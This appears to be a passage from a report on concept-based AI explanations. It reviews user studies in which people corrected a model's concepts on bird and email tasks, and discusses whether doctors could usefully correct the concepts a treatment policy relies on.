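Overall, people who saw concepts were not significantly more accurate than those who saw only the model's answer. But people who saw fixed concepts correctly judged 68% of the emails the model got wrong, compared with 55% for those who saw only its answer. This is the most direct evidence so far that concepts can help people resist wrong advice. The effect did not recur in the bird task, where concepts helped mainly when the model was right.

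About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. Excluding them, accuracy in the bird task was 86%, significantly higher than with the answer alone. That comparison is less reliable, because people who chose to use the feature may already have been more careful. Bogani and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole difference, since excluding the same kind of people did not change the result in the email task. They suspect corrections work better for concepts people can recognise easily, such as a striped chest, than for vaguer ones such as "time pressure".

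Participants also made mistakes when correcting concepts. In the bird task, they changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the right ones. If a model got 950 of 1,000 concepts right, people correcting at these rates would change about 17 of the 50 wrong ones and about 48 of the 950 right ones. If they kept all those changes, there would be more errors than before. Many changes may have been experiments, as with the dermatologists. The simulated corrections that Koh and colleagues tested were always right.

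A hospital could reduce this risk with software that lets doctors try out a different value to see how the advice would change, and that asks them to confirm before it treats the value as a correction.

### Would concepts work better for treatment decisions?

No published study appears to have let clinicians correct the concepts a treatment policy uses. Whether they would do it well is therefore a matter of judgement, and one can argue either way from the experiments.

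The main argument for concepts is that a doctor can check them against the patient, whereas a ranking offers little to check. Concepts would also let doctors add what they find at the bedside. In the 2023 study by Sivaraman and colleagues, 11 of the 24 clinicians wanted more information before deciding, for example from an ultrasound or from raising the patient's legs to see how the circulation responds. The AI Clinician cannot take in such findings, but a concept policy can take them in as corrections, as it did for the woman with pneumonia.

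The first argument against giving doctors explanations, or the chance to correct concepts, is that people make little use of either. Doctors on a busy ward would have even less time for them. Many of the concepts a treatment policy needs, such as "the infection is under control", are also more like the vague concepts in the emails than like a clear one such as "striped chest".

Correct concepts may even make bad advice more convincing. Jacobs and colleagues showed clinicians four correct statements about the patient, and the clinicians made their worst choices when those statements accompanied wrong advice. A policy that draws the wrong conclusion from true statements could mislead a doctor in the same way. Being able to read the policy's rule might help, but only if the doctor evaluates the rule as well as the statements.

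Concepts are therefore most likely to help when the program's assessment of the patient is wrong and the doctor already knows the right one. To test this, researchers could give doctors recommendations from a treatment policy that sometimes assesses the patient incorrectly, sometimes applies a bad rule and sometimes lacks an important concept. They could randomly vary whether the doctors see no explanation, a ranking, fixed concepts or concepts they can correct.

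Such an experiment would have to be larger than those so far. Suppose doctors stop 83% of unsafe recommendations without concepts, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting an increase to 92% with them. They would need about 210 unsafe recommendations for each version, or somewhat more because each doctor would judge several. The simulated-room experiment had 76 in total.
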